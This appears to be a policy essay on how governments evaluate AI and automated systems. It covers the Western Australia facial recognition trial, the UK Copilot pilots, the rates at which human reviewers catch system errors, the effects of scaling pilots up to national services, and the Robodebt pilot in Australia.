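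In its May 2026 equality impact assessment, the force warned that the system may miss young children, people whose faces have changed through surgery or illness, and people whose reference photographs predate a gender transition. These misses affect safety as well as arrests, because the alert list includes missing people. If the system fails to recognise a missing 12-year-old, nobody is wrongly stopped and the published error rate does not change.

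The Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) said reviews after each deployment would assess "detection accuracy" as well as false positives. To do that properly, the force would need to know who had walked past without setting off an alert, for example by planting volunteers, as the Cambridge researchers did in Essex. The force deletes the biometric data of people who do not match, which protects their privacy but means nobody can check later for misses.

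The same document answers "No" to whether the activity would "primarily or especially affect Aboriginal people". The question is in a section that can trigger a further assessment when an agency makes an information-sharing agreement, so the answer may not reflect a study of the trial's effects. But it is in tension with the equality assessment, which tells officers to recognise that some groups may be over-represented on the alert list. That assessment also committed police to monitoring the list, alerts, arrests and complaints by ethnicity, and to reviewing the threshold, the list criteria or the locations if they found a disparity.

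The headline results are not broken down by ethnicity. Even if they were, nine incorrect alerts would be too few to show whether the software made more mistakes with Aboriginal people. Two of the other promised comparisons would be much more informative. The force has the whole alert list, so it can calculate the share of Aboriginal people on it without sampling error, and it has 292 alerts and 122 arrests to analyse. If Aboriginal people were heavily over-represented on the list, even a system that never made a mistake would send officers to them more often than to others. Whether that was justified would depend on how police chose the names, which an error rate does not measure.

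Burt (2026) reported in *Western Australia Police criticized for cutting corners on LFR consultation, PIA* that Aboriginal advocates and the privacy watchdog called the consultation rushed and inadequate. The Office of the Information Commissioner WA (2026), the state's privacy regulator, said that police had not invited it to any formal consultation and that it had no input into the trial's design. An earlier consultation could have produced a list of harms to count. Once the van was on the street, police could add questions to their reviews only for later deployments.

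### The argument over whether the trial worked

Police Commissioner Col Blanch argued in September that the arrests, then 79, were only part of the trial's benefit. In an interview reported in 6PR's *Police hail deterrence as real success of AI facial recognition trial* (2026), he pointed to a tangible increase in community safety and to visible deterrence. This is a serious argument, because if the van discourages offenders from entering a shopping street, the benefit will not appear in the arrest count, and a completely successful deterrent might produce no arrests.

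The arrests can't be evidence that the deployments deterred crime. To measure deterrence, the force would need to compare crime at the 43 locations with crime at similar places the van did not visit, and check whether offenders had merely moved a few streets away. With 100 deployments to schedule, it could have chosen some of the dates and places at random. A marked police van with several officers beside it may deter people without facial recognition, so the best comparison would include some days with the van present and the software switched off.

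RTRFM's *WA Facial Recognition Trial Raises Ethical Questions* (2026) accepted that the September figures showed the technology could identify people of interest, but said they did not necessarily tell the full story. Blanch had also argued that the system was less intrusive than ordinary CCTV because it blurs the faces of people who do not match and stores nothing about them. Dali Kaafar, who directs Macquarie University's cybersecurity hub, told The Guardian that this comparison was misleading. Ordinary cameras do not identify anyone, whereas this system analyses every face in view and compares it with a database. Biometric Update relayed his remarks and the regulator's view that police collect personal information even when they keep it only for a moment.

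People who object to the scanning itself would count everyone who walked past as affected, not just nine people. Better software would not reduce that number. Evaluators can report it and ask the public whether the results justify scanning that many people, but no accuracy figure will resolve the disagreement.

The force is now internally evaluating the system's performance, operational effectiveness, community impact and compliance. It has said it will use set performance measures, and the evaluation could still supply the missing figures. The privacy assessment also included a commitment to independent audits. These would be valuable because the force has already described the technology on its results page as a "new and important tool" that it is introducing.

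### Twenty-six minutes a day

Evaluators of office software also have to choose what to count. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial in which 20,000 British government employees used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, between September 30 and December 31, 2024. The trial's best-known result is that users saved 26 minutes a day, or nearly two weeks a year (Horton, *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2025).

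The 26-minute figure is based on participants' own reports, as Microsoft acknowledged even though it had an interest in presenting the result as solid. To estimate a time saving, a user has to imagine how long a task would have taken without the tool. People can remember the email that Copilot drafted in ten seconds more easily than the quarter of an hour they spent repairing a bad summary. The user may also never learn that the tool has created work for somebody else. Saving 26 minutes a day adds up to 260 minutes over ten working days. If one error in a summary during that time takes a colleague three hours to sort out, it cancels about 70% of the saving, but the user can still honestly report 26 minutes a day.

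Ministers presented the trial as a success. A written statement to the UK Parliament (2025) described the methodology as robust and listed four aims: to improve satisfaction, reduce effort, improve the quality of tasks and cut the time spent on routine work. None of these aims concerns the people affected by the civil servants' work. The Government Digital Service report has sections on adoption, time savings, benefits and user feedback, but none devoted to harmful errors.

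The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial with 1,000 licences and ran its own evaluation. According to its report, about 70% of participants were volunteers and the department chose the other 30% at random. That is better than relying on volunteers alone, who tend to be enthusiasts. But only about 300 participants agreed to let the department analyse their data, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. If those 300 saved 30 minutes a day and the other 700 saved ten, the average would be 16 minutes, but an evaluator who saw only the first group's data would report 30.

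The department found small time savings on most tasks, with the largest on written work. Staff who used Copilot to schedule meetings or generate images took longer than they would have without it. According to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025), the report "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity". Productivity may still have improved, because the evaluation had no counterfactual estimate of what the same staff would have produced without the tool and so was poorly suited to detecting an improvement. The result is still a useful correction to the headline figure, because an employee who saves 26 minutes may not spend them on more or better work.

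The department set out to study risks as well as benefits, and it looked at the quality of Copilot's output. Computing reported that accuracy varied significantly from task to task. This finding is more relevant to safety than the cross-government figure, but it is not a count of harmful errors. To count those, an evaluator would have to find mistakes in finished documents, identify who relied on those documents, and record the consequences.

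A third trial, at the Department for Work and Pensions, compared users with non-users and estimated that Copilot raised job satisfaction by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale and the perceived quality of work by 0.49 points. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* reports these estimates and the department's acknowledgement that it did not allocate licences at random, had no measurements from before the trial, and relied on users' own reports. A user who has overlooked an error in a polished letter will rate the letter highly, so perceived quality can rise even when more errors go unnoticed.

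### When funding depends on the figure

A measure becomes less reliable once money depends on it, because staff can often improve the figure without improving the service. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Managers can distort a measure without lying, by making a series of defensible choices that all favour the number their funder will read.

For example, suppose 400 people on an alert list walk past facial recognition cameras during a trial, and the police force can choose between two alert thresholds.

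| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Listed people recognised | 320 | 200 |
| Listed people missed | 80 | 200 |
| False alerts | 40 | 5 |
| Share of alerts that are wrong | 11% | 2.4% |

A force whose funding depended on a low error rate would choose the higher threshold. It would stop fewer innocent people but miss 120 more of the people it was looking for. Its published results would show only the improvement. If the funding depended on arrests instead, the force would have reason to choose the lower threshold and add people with minor warrants to the list. Arrests would then rise even if the cameras found no additional dangerous offenders.

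According to Western Australia's privacy assessment, funding for the project is undetermined and will be the subject of a later submission. The force therefore has an interest in a good result, and it is conducting the evaluation itself. Nobody has shown that it chose its threshold or its locations for that reason, and a cautious threshold is easy to defend on other grounds. But publishing the detection rate beside the error rate would remove the suspicion, because readers would see if raising the threshold to lower the error rate had also lowered the detection rate.

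Savings targets can do more damage because they change the service itself. The British government wants £45 billion a year in productivity savings across the public sector, and AI tools are central to the plan. An official could turn a saving of 26 minutes in a 7.4-hour day into a 6% cut in staff. If the department makes the cut before anyone has confirmed the saving, the remaining staff will have less time to check the tool's output. More errors will get through and staff will notice fewer of them, so the department's records may show no drop in quality. If a manager then asks for time to look for errors, the department would have to give up part of a saving it has already spent.

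### Office tools and decisions about people

Supporters of the Copilot trials can reasonably argue that time saved is the right measure for low-risk office tools. A civil servant who asks Copilot to shorten an email can immediately see and fix a poor result, and careful participants will subtract the time spent on the fix when they estimate the time saved. The Department for Business and Trade discovered in this way that the tool was slow at scheduling. Hiring experts to search thousands of shortened emails for harm would cost more than any harm they were likely to find.

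The defence holds as long as the person who uses the output can check it easily and would suffer most of the harm if it were wrong. It covers a first draft of a speech, a search through one's own inbox or a formula for a spreadsheet whose totals the user already knows. It fails when the output enters a record that somebody else will use to make a decision about a third person, because a mistake then harms that person rather than the user who saved time.

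The same software can carry different risks depending on the task. A benefits official might use Copilot to summarise a meeting about office parking and then to summarise a telephone call with a claimant. If the second summary leaves out the claimant's illness, a colleague who reads it a month later may cut off a payment. Officials may therefore misjudge the risk if they classify the product only when they buy it and never look at how staff use it.

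Summaries from the AI transcription tools that the Ada Lovelace Institute studied needed specialist checks once they went into care records. The Home Office was right to have specialists check its asylum summaries, which needed that scrutiny from the start.

The count of 150,000 summarised probation meetings measures only how much staff used the tools. It would be more useful to know whether probation officers spent the time they saved with the people they supervise. In social work, the equivalent would be whether families received the right help, because a council can complete every assessment on time while more families receive the wrong kind.

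Outcomes take longer to measure than hours saved and have many causes, so a three-month pilot will seldom show that a summarising tool improved children's lives. An agency can still measure something more closely related to harm than hours saved, such as mistakes in case summaries that could change a decision. Specialists could compare a random sample of summaries with the original recordings and count only those mistakes. If they found none in 300 summaries, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of summaries with such a mistake would be about 1%, by the rule of three.

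That is a small amount of work compared with the scale at which these tools operate. Suppose 20,000 employees each produce one summary a day for 60 working days, for a total of 1.2 million. If one in 100 goes into somebody's case file, and 2% of those contain a serious mistake, 240 people would have a false statement in their records. The average summary would still be harmless, and the employees could truthfully report that the tool had saved them 26 minutes a day.

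## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

Agencies often answer worries about such mistakes by pointing out that a person checks the system's output. In the Medicare pilot a clinician reviews each denial, and in Western Australia a police officer looked at each alert before approaching anyone. How much protection this gives depends on how many errors the reviewers miss:

errors reaching the public = system's error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

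Suppose a system gets 5% of cases wrong both in the pilot and in routine service. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors during the pilot, an error reaches the public in 0.5% of cases. If they catch only 60% in routine service, an error reaches the public in 2% of cases. An agency with a million cases a year would have planned for 5,000 errors to reach the public, but 20,000 would.

| | System's error rate | Share of errors caught | Errors reaching the public |
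|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| Routine service, same system | 5% | 60% | 2% |
| Routine service, better system | 2% | 60% | 0.8% |

In the last row, the agency has bought a system that makes less than half as many errors, but the public is still worse off than during the pilot. The improvement may have contributed to the decline in checking, because a reviewer who has approved 49 good outputs in a row has little reason to expect the 50th to be wrong.

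Reviewers can also add errors by changing outputs that were right. Write *e* for the system's error rate, *r* for the share of errors that reviewers catch and *w* for the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. Then:

wrong decisions = *e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

If the system gets 5% of decisions wrong, and reviewers correct 90% of those errors but wrongly change 2% of the correct decisions, then 2.4% of final decisions are wrong, and reviewers cause most of those errors. If reviewers wrongly change 5% of the correct decisions, the total rises to 5.25%, slightly worse than the 5% without review.

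### Why reviewers may do better in a pilot

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A pilot may show little of it because its reviewers and their working conditions are unusual.

Caseload is probably the easiest difference to overlook. If a caseworker has two hours a day for checking and receives ten summaries, she can spend 12 minutes on each. If the agency later sends her 40, she has three minutes for each, which is too short to read a long transcript, however diligent she is. The first users also tend to get more training, often from the people who built the tool and know its weaknesses. Staff who join two years later may get only a short online course.

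People also work more carefully when they know they are being studied. The Home Office's asylum caseworkers logged their own cases during the trial, which would have reminded them each time that officials would examine the results.

The Department for Business and Trade mostly used volunteers in its Copilot trial, and the effect of doing so is harder to predict. An enthusiast may trust the tool too much, but may also have used it enough to know when it goes wrong. Experience could also improve routine review, since someone who has read 500 summaries may have learned that the tool confuses dates. An agency therefore can't assume that the pilot's catch rate will last, but the rate could rise as well as fall.

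### Police who took a match for proof

Retrospective facial recognition gives some idea of how reviewers check a tool's matches once it is in everyday use. Police submit a stored image, such as a frame from a security camera, and the software searches a database for people who look similar. A match is supposed to count only as intelligence, meaning a reason to look into someone, and officers need other evidence before they act on it.

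His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police in England and Wales, published an inspection of retrospective facial recognition searches in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays The Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence. Some made too few further enquiries before acting on a possible match. The inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action.

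"Some" and "a small number" do not give a rate at which reviewers miss errors. Inspectors also look for weaknesses, and they were examining an established service, so their findings can't show whether checking was better at the start. But an investigator who believes that a match is evidence has no reason to look for a mistake, and a few such people can greatly lower the overall catch rate. If nine investigators in ten catch 90% of wrong matches and the tenth catches none, the overall catch rate is 81%, and the share of errors missed rises from 10% to 19%.

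Even a low rate of missed errors matters because police run so many facial recognition searches. UK police ran 291,341 in the year to March 31, 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspection figures in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. Somebody therefore had to judge whether the software had found the right person in about 216,000 searches. If police acted on a wrong match in one in 1,000 of those searches, they would do so about 216 times a year.

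In searches of the national police database, a trained operator compares the images by eye before an investigating officer sees a match. How much the officer's check adds depends on whether the officer judges independently. If each person misses 20% of wrong matches and they judge independently, only 4% get past both. But if the officer assumes the operator was right, 20% get through, the same as with the operator alone.

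Staff can also make the software less reliable. The inspectors found that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which made the system's matches less reliable. Specially trained operators in a pilot might upload better images and check matches better, in which case officials would underestimate how often the software errs in wider use and how often staff miss its errors. The algorithm is also more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so poor checking would harm them more.

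Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, told the New Statesman (2026) that officers were becoming led by technology. He founded a police unit that matches faces by eye, so he has a professional attachment to that method, but the inspection partly supports his complaint. Ben Russell, the police lead for facial recognition, replied to the inspectors that forces remained committed to using the technology responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its possibilities.

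Poor records make it hard to tell how common the problem is. CaraComp says the inspectors found missing records, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. The Information Commissioner's Office found that forces complied with data protection requirements less often for retrospective than for live facial recognition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The regulator also wanted forces to make sure that staff understood their roles, Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reported. A force that had logged each match, the enquiries that followed and the outcome could calculate how often its reviewers caught the system's errors.

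### Risk scores in child protection

De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused the county's risk-scoring tool to show some wrong scores. The screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, and they often overrode it.

The fault was in effect an accidental test with known errors that the screeners did not know they were taking, so the result is more convincing than a demonstration with volunteers. But the affected cases were not a random sample, and scores distorted by a technical fault may look odder than the model's ordinary errors. If the model learned from past decisions that treated poor families too harshly, a screener who judges those families the same way may find its scores sensible.

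*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025, revised February 2026) reports a later randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. The trial compared children whose cases social workers discussed with a risk score to children whose cases they discussed without one. It covered 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022.

Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five workers went through the latest reports. They read the caller's allegation aloud, then someone, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. For households in the treatment group, it showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child. For the others, it showed nothing. The score predicted whether the child would go into foster care within two years. The chance was less than 0.5% for a score of 1 and 48% for a score of 20. The team talked until everyone agreed on whether to send an investigator. A family stayed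 in the same group if someone reported it again, so the researchers could follow the same children over time.

Workers wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Children in the group with visible scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups. Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations. For comparison, children whom the county placed in foster care scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children.

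The workers investigated more children who later turned out to have been in danger than the control teams did, and fewer children in better health, but no more high-scoring children overall. They also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, whom the control teams had investigated at unusually high rates. That finding is less certain because Black children made up only about 4% of the sample.

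The teams could use their own judgement partly because they had information the model lacked. The model relied mostly on a family's history with the agency, and its inputs did not include the current allegation. Before the trial, the workers had gone through examples of this limitation, such as a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, who would get a low score even though state law required an investigation. The team's notes suggest that the score drew attention to changes in the family's circumstances, and most of the benefit came in complicated cases.

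The evidence is good but not overwhelming. The result for the harm index barely reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.046), and the researchers had preregistered the index's six components but not the index itself. Legal and practical obstacles also prevented them from testing the score without human judgement, so their conclusion that workers with the tool would outperform the tool alone comes from simulations.

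The workers knew about the trial, which might have encouraged them to think harder about each score. But this can't easily explain the difference between the groups, since the same pool of about 170 workers handled both. Seventeen months is also long enough for some of the novelty to wear off. Grimon and Mills mention a trial of a similar tool by Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022), which found slightly shorter team discussions but had too little data to detect effects on the children.

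The Colorado trial didn't include deliberately wrong scores, so it doesn't show how often reviewers catch errors. It measured what happened to children under the whole arrangement of score, training and group discussion, which is more useful for deciding whether to keep the tool. A county that installed the same software but had one worker read the score before the allegation would not have this evidence for its own arrangement.

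### When the output is an essay

A facial match and a risk score are short outputs that a person can weigh against other information, but many newer tools write paragraphs. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues that human review breaks down with these tools. The paper, by researchers at the University of Leeds, is about police use of general-purpose AI, meaning systems built on large language models that attempt any task a user can describe.

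They argue that a narrow tool and the officer using it do different jobs. The software performs a fixed task with a known error rate, and the officer decides whether its answer makes sense given everything else about the case. A general-purpose model that summarises intelligence or assesses a witness's account takes over the officer's own analysis. To find a mistake in the model's output, the officer has to know the correct analysis or work it out. An officer who already knows it doesn't need the tool, and working it out takes the time the tool was supposed to save, so an agency can't have both careful checking and the time savings.

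Relins and Birks also argue against relying on experts to evaluate the model before deployment. They believe that the criteria, methods and earlier findings an expert would need don't yet exist for open-ended police work. A summary can leave out relevant evidence or give it the wrong emphasis while every sentence in it is true. Fluent writing makes this harder to notice. They cite an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because its explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. Relins and Birks want police to stop using such models in operations until researchers have developed suitable tests for particular policing tasks.

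They overestimate how well people can oversee the output of narrow tools. Facial recognition is one such tool, yet the inspectors found investigators who misunderstood what a match was. The persuasion experiment is also quite different from a police summary, which nobody has tuned to be persuasive.

The main argument depends on checking a text being as much work as writing it, and often it is less. The Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews are a good test because every statement in them should correspond to something in the transcript. The summary tool saved caseworkers 23 minutes per transcript, or 32% of their reviewing time, so reviewing one without it must have taken about 72 minutes. The pilot version did not link statements to the relevant lines of the transcript. If a summary had 30 statements with such links, and a caseworker could check each in 20 seconds, checking them all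 would take ten minutes and still leave 13 of the 23 minutes saved.

Links would expose statements with no basis in the transcript, but not omissions. Suppose an applicant says on page 12 that soldiers detained her and on page 41 that they killed her brother. If the summary mentions only the detention, the caseworker can follow every link, find every statement correct and never reach page 41. Somebody has to read the whole transcript to find what is missing, and Relins and Birks are right that this check repeats the work.

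The agency could have a specialist do this for a random tenth of cases. At 72 minutes each, that would add an average of about seven minutes per case and still save about six. Officials could use the sample to estimate how often the tool leaves out something important, but the checks would not protect applicants in the other nine-tenths of cases. If omissions were common, the ministry would have to read everything and would lose the time saved.

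The Home Office's specialists did assess every summary, so experts can evaluate free text when they have a source to compare it with and some agreement about what the text is for. The objection is much stronger when the output is a judgement. If a model reads a dozen police reports and concludes that a woman is at low risk from her former partner, a reviewer can't confirm that by finding a line in the reports and has to assess the risk independently. Relins and Birks also point out that a supervisor may later rely on a routine incident summary to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety, although the officer who approved it may have checked it only as paperwork.

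### Measuring review during a pilot

Agencies tend to record how often staff override a system, because the software can count overrides automatically. The count is nearly useless unless the agency also knows which overrides were right. In a hypothetical example, two offices each receive 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that staff override | 64 | 64 |
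| Wrong outputs corrected | 45 | 15 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 19 | 49 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 5 | 35 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 24 | 84 |

An override rate can suggest that staff are judging independently, but it doesn't show whether they are correcting errors or adding them. Offices A and B could both report that staff overrode the system 6.4% of the time, even if overrides halved the number of errors in Office A and increased it in Office B. To distinguish the two, the evaluator needs an independent judgement of the overridden cases and of a random sample of the accepted ones.

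Planting errors for reviewers to find measures the catch rate more directly. By the formula for comparing two groups, an evaluator would need only about 29 planted errors in each round of testing to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 60%. For the same chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, the evaluator would need about 200 in each round. The evaluator should spread the errors over many reviewers, because results from the same reviewer tend to be correlated.

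The planted errors also have to be rare and ordinary. If one file in three contains an obvious mistake, staff will notice the test and check more carefully. At one planted error in every 50 cases, a round of 29 errors would need 1,450 cases. The agency can plant the errors in copies of closed cases, or in live cases if a supervisor intercepts each one before the decision takes effect. Some errors should be omissions, because a reviewer who is good at spotting a wrong date may still miss that an illness has been left out.

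Reviewers may miss an error because of automation bias or because they would have got the case wrong anyway. To separate the two, the evaluator can give the same closed cases to two randomly chosen groups of staff and show the system's wrong answer to only one group. If 85% of unaided staff reach the right decision, but only 60% of those shown the wrong answer do, then seeing it lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points. Training staff to be more sceptical of the system might recover some of that loss, but it would do little to reduce the 15% error rate among unaided staff.

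Time per case is easy to log and can give an early warning. If reviewers approve summaries of 50-page transcripts after two minutes, they can't be reading the transcripts. Long times are weaker evidence that they are, since a file can be open while no one is reading it. Falling times may also mean that staff have become more efficient, so the evaluator should compare them with the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. A reviewer who has gone from 12 minutes to six and still catches 90% of the errors has probably become better at the job.

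The agency then has to repeat the measurements after several months, with ordinary staff and ordinary caseloads. A 12-week pilot is too short for this, but it can imitate some of the conditions. For two weeks, the agency could give reviewers, including some with only the standard training, as many files as they would receive in the full service. If the catch rate dropped from 90% to 60% in that time, officials would know about the fourfold increase in harm while the system was still handling a few hundred cases.

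## What changes when a pilot becomes a national service

Reviewers' attention can drop when a pilot becomes a national service, but other things can change too. The table lists the main changes that can make an accurate pilot result untrue at scale.

| What changes | Why the pilot's result no longer holds |
|---|---|
| Mix of cases | The full service receives more of the cases that the system handles badly |
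| Volume per reviewer | Staff have less time for each output and miss more errors |
| Manual checks | The agency drops a check that was correcting errors during the pilot |
| Sites | New offices have different populations, worse records or less interested managers |
| Threshold or model version | The agency or its supplier alters the system after the evaluation |
| People's behaviour | Claimants, fraudsters and staff learn what triggers a flag and change what they enter |
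| Appeals | Appeals arrive faster than anyone can hear them, so mistakes last longer |

### A different mix of cases

Suppose a benefits system gets 1% of simple claims and 10% of complex claims wrong. If 5% of the claims in the pilot are complex, the overall error rate is:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

If 30% of claims are complex in the national service, the rate becomes:

0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 10% = 3.7%

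The system's error rate is two and a half times as high, even though it is no worse at either kind of claim. A service handling a million claims a year would make 37,000 errors instead of the planned 14,500, and 30,000 of those errors would affect people with complex claims.

Agencies often have good reasons to keep difficult cases out of a pilot, as Utah did when it excluded severe acne from Nolla's pilot. An official who knows the error rate for each kind of case can still forecast the 3.7% national error rate by putting the national mix of cases into the formula. But a pilot of 400 claims, 5% of them complex, includes only 20 complex claims. If the system gets two of those 20 wrong, the true error rate for complex claims could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%, and the forecast for the national service would range from about 1.5% to nearly 10%.

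### Why early sites look better than later ones

*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), by the economist Hunt Allcott, examines whether a programme's results at its first sites predict its results at later ones. The company Opower sent American households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours', and tested the letters in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict savings at the next 101, and the predictions were substantially too high. Utilities in more environmentalist areas had tended to join first, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also began with heavy users and later extended the letters to people with less to save.

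Each of those trials was randomised, so the early results were valid for the places where they ran. The trials measured energy savings, but the same kind of selection can also hide safety errors. If an agency asks for volunteers, the offices that agree may have tidy records and a manager who likes the project. The Home Office chose offices for its asylum pilot partly because they were available, and an office with staff to spare may also have more time to check summaries.

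Omar Al-Ubaydli, John List and Dana Suskind reviewed the wider problem in *What Can We Learn from Experiments?* (2017) and found that effects measured in small studies commonly shrink a great deal at scale. Their explanations include unrepresentative participants and conditions, and mistaken statistical inference. Chance can mislead officials even when every site is typical, because they tend to extend the trials with the best results, and some of those results are due to luck.

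Suppose ten councils try the same tool, which gets 5% of cases wrong everywhere, and each council checks 60 outputs. Councils will find three errors on average, but there is an 88% chance that at least one council will find no more than one. A ministry that bases the national service on that council's pilot would expect an error rate below 2%.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

Robodebt was a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Its software followed fixed rules written by programmers and learned nothing from data. Its lesson still applies to evaluating AI because its pilot depended on the same choices about cases, checks and measures as an AI pilot does. Fixed rules are also easier to test than a language model, so technical difficulty can't excuse the failure to catch their errors.

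Australian law based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, but the tax office held totals that employers had reported for longer periods, often a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, divided a person's annual earnings evenly among 26 fortnights and compared each share with the income the person had reported for that fortnight. The department invited the person to explain any gap and demanded repayment if they could not show that the original report was right.

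In a hypothetical example, a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 in earnings over the whole year, or A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. She receives a demand for A$2,600 that she does not owe, and a 10% recovery fee could bring it to A$2,860.

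The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, investigated a similar case after a casual security guard complained. The guard said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. The website prompted him to confirm his annual income, and he did, because the figure was correct. The system then averaged it and calculated a debt of A$3,777. After he asked for a reassessment, the department reduced the debt to zero.

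Under the older process, data matching found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and DHS investigated the roughly 20,000 with the highest risk. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes how a compliance officer contacted the person and, if necessary, used legal powers to get fortnightly payroll records from the employer. Guidelines allowed averaging only after the officer had tried every possible way to find the actual income. Robodebt ended the requests to employers, and its online version also removed the officer from most cases.

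### What the Robodebt pilot measured

A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on March 25, 2015. DHS ran its pilot in May and June, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, dates the start to April. On either date the pilot began after the approval, although Glenn described it as coming before the request for approval. The pilot could still have influenced the rollout, but the department began a manual version of the scheme on July 1 and did not finish its report on the pilot until August 25.

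The pilot covered 1,000 people and then another 1,600 from several risk categories. Staff did the work that the website would later do. Glenn's report gives the results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reviews that ended in a debt | 69.6% |
| Average debt | A$2,546 |
| People who contacted the department after the first letter | 40% |
| Share of those people who went ahead with the tax office's figures | 50% |
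| Appeals | 45, or about 2% |

These figures describe how much money the scheme might raise and how people would respond, but include no comparison of the averaged debts with payslips. DHS noted that appeals were below the usual rate, but its review officers had finished only eight by the time of the report. They had changed the debt in five and set it aside in two. Most of the changes corrected slight miscalculations, and people who appeal are not a random sample. Even so, seven changes in eight appeals should have prompted someone to check debts that nobody had appealed.

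The pilot was large enough to forecast how much the scheme would rely on averaging. If 60% of people didn't respond and half of the other 40% accepted the tax office's figures, about 80% of reviews would go ahead without better evidence of fortnightly income. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), by January 27, 2017, 76% of the people subject to the online system, or 99,404, had debts based on averaging.

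DHS had also found, in a 2014 analysis, that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount calculated manually, according to the Attorney-General's Department. At that rate, checking one debt by hand would have a 95% chance of finding a difference. Some of the differences may have been a few dollars, and some may have favoured the recipient, so the pilot should have measured their size and direction. Glenn later asked whether the department had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low, and it had not.

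### From 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week

| Period | Process | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | Officers could get payroll records from employers | About 20,000 reviews a year |
| Pilot in 2015 | Staff relied on tax office figures if people did not respond | 2,600 people |
| From July 2015 | Officers used the new approach manually | 100,000 cases |
| July 2016 | Limited release of the online system | About 1,000 people |
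| From September 2016 | Full release of the online system | 20,000 notices a week |

The department was soon sending out as many notices each week as the number of reviews it used to conduct in a year. It planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, roughly 39 times the old annual number.

The cases changed as well. Officers had always taken the highest-risk discrepancies first, the manual version covered the next 100,000, and the online system received the rest. Glenn pointed out that these may have included more discrepancies that were not debts. He also noted that everyone who responded during the manual version had spoken to an officer who could listen to an explanation and enter the right figures.

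People using the online system had to work out what it needed from them. The first letters left out the compliance team's telephone number, and DHS had not tested the screens with users. If someone had reported wages from "Maccas", the system might not recognise the employer as McDonald's. An officer could have settled that by searching a business register or asking the person. The Royal Commission found that DHS fully released the system without properly evaluating the pilot or the manual version.

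Glenn defended the department by noting that about 20% of people contacted turned out to have no debt, compared with 17% to 25.5% under the old process. He was right to correct critics who called this a 20% error rate, because a letter asking about a discrepancy is not yet a demand for money. But the stable figure was poor evidence that the debts were accurate. Officers had usually looked for payroll records before raising a debt under the old process, whereas the new one could raise a debt when nobody replied to a letter sent to an old address. In a later paper, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office itself described a shift in the quality of information the department would accept when making decisions.

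Glenn listed five complainants whose debts fell from about A$16,200 in total to about A$1,200 after reassessment. Five complaints can't establish an error rate, and he suggested that the department test a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had never responded. He suggested this in April 2017, after the department had raised tens of thousands of debts by averaging.

### Whether a larger pilot could have exposed the legal flaw

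In late 2014, before the pilot began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. A brief to ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to the Cabinet committee the next month did not mention averaging and said the way the government assessed income would not change.

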